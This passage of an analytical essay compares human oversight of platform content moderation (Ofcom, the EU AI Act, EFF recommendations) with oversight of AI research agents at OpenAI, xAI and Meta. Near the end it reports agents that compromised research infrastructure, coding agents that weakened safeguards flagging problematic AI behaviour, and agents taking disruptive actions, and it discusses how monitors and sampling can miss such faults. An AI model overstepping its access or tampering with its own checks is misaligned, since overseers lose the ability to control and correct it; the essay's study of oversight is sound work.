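Britain's rules come closest to directly limiting staff cuts. Under Ofcom's codes, large or riskier services should resource moderation well enough to enforce their own policies, and should set targets for speed and accuracy. They should take account of the languages their British users speak and of events that could suddenly increase the work, such as riots like those of 2024, when TikTok had to borrow about 100 people from other teams. But the codes don't require a particular number of human moderators, and a company can depart from them if it meets its legal duties some other way. TikTok could therefore argue that its London cuts complied, and Ofcom would need accuracy figures from before and after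 the cuts to dispute that.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

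But the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include content moderation, so Article 14 wouldn't have applied to the main systems at X, TikTok or Meta described here. The EU has also postponed the article's oversight duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems on the list, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The duty didn't change. Raposo (2026) thinks, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time.

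None of these laws requires anything like the audit above. The DSA's reporting rules come closest because they require companies to report error rates by language, but companies can choose how to measure them.

### EFF's recommendations

In July 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, made eight recommendations to companies and lawmakers. Six are for companies:

- use automation to help human moderators, not replace them
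- be open about when and how automation makes decisions
- audit the systems regularly for bias, especially in languages with few resources and in conflict zones
- let users appeal and explain the context, with people deciding the appeals promptly
- assess the effects on human rights regularly and publish the results
- hold outside suppliers to the same standards

The other two ask lawmakers not to require automated moderation, even in effect, and not to dictate how platforms are designed in order to favour or disfavour particular expression.

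Good evidence supports the recommendation on audits. EFF cites leaked Meta documents reporting that software meant to detect terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. It also cites research by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found that labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili contained errors, partly because companies hire few annotators who speak those languages. An audit in those languages would need new labels from fluent speakers, since the existing labels may contain the same errors the audit is meant to find.

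EFF goes further than the DSA on appeals by asking that a person make the decision, not just supervise it. At five minutes each, the hypothetical platform's roughly 10,000 daily appeals would require about 140 reviewers, many more than the audit needs but far fewer than checking every flag would.

The advice never to replace moderators goes too far if it covers every routine decision. Pinterest's best model did slightly better than a single trained reviewer, and few people would want a person to look again at every known image of child abuse. But an organisation can't safely give up the ability to find out when its software is wrong. The advice makes more sense for sensitive cases, which EFF gives as an example of what people should handle.

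### AI laboratories

Companies that develop AI face the same choice, since they also employ people to label data, check systems and investigate faults. In September 2025, xAI laid off at least 500 members of the team that labelled data for its chatbot, Grok, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025), citing Business Insider. The company told staff by email that it no longer needed most of its "generalist AI tutor positions". Those laid off lost access to its systems immediately, but xAI paid them until their contracts ended or until 30 November, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025).

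At the same time, xAI said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields including medicine, finance and safety. This is sensible if the model already handles ordinary questions well, because a doctor is much more likely than a generalist to recognise a dangerous medical answer. The sudden loss of access is harder to defend, since people who can't log in can't hand over their work. *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports that xAI paused hiring of specialists in June 2026. The company may already have had enough specialists by then.

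These tutors mainly trained AI models, as did many of the data labellers who lost their jobs at TikTok in London and at Covalen in Dublin. The tutors' departure leaves xAI with fewer people who have long practice at judging Grok's answers, though it doesn't prove that the company lost its ability to oversee it.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from 1 August to 18 October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. Monitoring training runs is itself oversight work, and agents are a natural choice for it because it is tedious and a run can go wrong overnight.

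The 79% success rate may include many runs with nothing wrong, so it doesn't measure recall, the share of problems the agents caught. Recall matters more for safety, as it does with content classifiers. OpenAI could estimate it by introducing faults into small runs and counting how many the agents found.

AI may also have done the scoring. For its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. It updated its method for some of the November figures. Any such classifier needs the kind of human sample described above, because it might accept a plausible report for the same reasons the agent wrote it.

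By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every day of human work. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But researchers were asking one another for less help. Several teams that held help sessions for colleagues with technical problems saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI presents this as a gain, and it probably is, because that team now spends the time improving its systems. But the team also hears less about what is going wrong, unless it finds out from the agents' conversations.

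OpenAI has shown that it can interrupt its own model development. In July 2026, it found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted one class of models further, and the computing power used for that class fell by 59% over the following week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the restriction left little hardware idle. Stopping one system may therefore disrupt a laboratory less than executives fear, although it did delay the affected models.

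OpenAI is also putting more effort into safety, unlike most of the platforms described here. According to EconoTimes, the number of workweeks spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any research area OpenAI tracked. It attributed the rise to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of the July incident.

Overseeing AI agents in research raises some of the same problems as overseeing automated moderation on platforms. Researchers who only approve agents' work will get less practice at doing it themselves, and a monitoring model may miss the same faults as the model it monitors. A researcher who sees a problem in a training run also needs the power to pause it.

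Random sampling works less well for AI laboratories than for platforms. A platform makes millions of similar decisions, and one wrong removal does limited harm, but a single action by a laboratory's agent may do more. If one of an agent's 100,000 actions is disastrous, a random sample of 3,800 has less than a 4% chance of including it. Checking also takes much longer. If reviewing a research task took an hour instead of a minute, the same sample would occupy 13 people for a quarter, for only one kind of task. Laboratories therefore need to monitor every action with software and have people review the most suspicious ones, plus a random sample to check the software.

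Agents with access to a company's code may also be able to tamper with their own audit, which content classifiers can't do. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The people who check such agents need logs and controls that the agents can't change. Meta's agents, which took disruptive actions on the company's infrastructure, are a closer comparison to OpenAI's agents than Meta's moderation software is.

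Outsiders also don't see most of a laboratory's mistakes. Twitter users noticed the "Memphis" suspensions themselves, and people can appeal when a platform removes their posts. A faulty training run prompts no appeals, so apart from leaks, the public depends on what the company discloses and what outside inspectors can find.

In November 2026, OpenAI began admitting outside inspectors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will independently evaluate the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. They will work on site in a secure environment, under agreed rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This resembles the independent assessment that the Oversight Board offered Meta. Unlike Ofcom, the four assessors are there at OpenAI's invitation and have no legal power to demand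 access that the company does not want to give.
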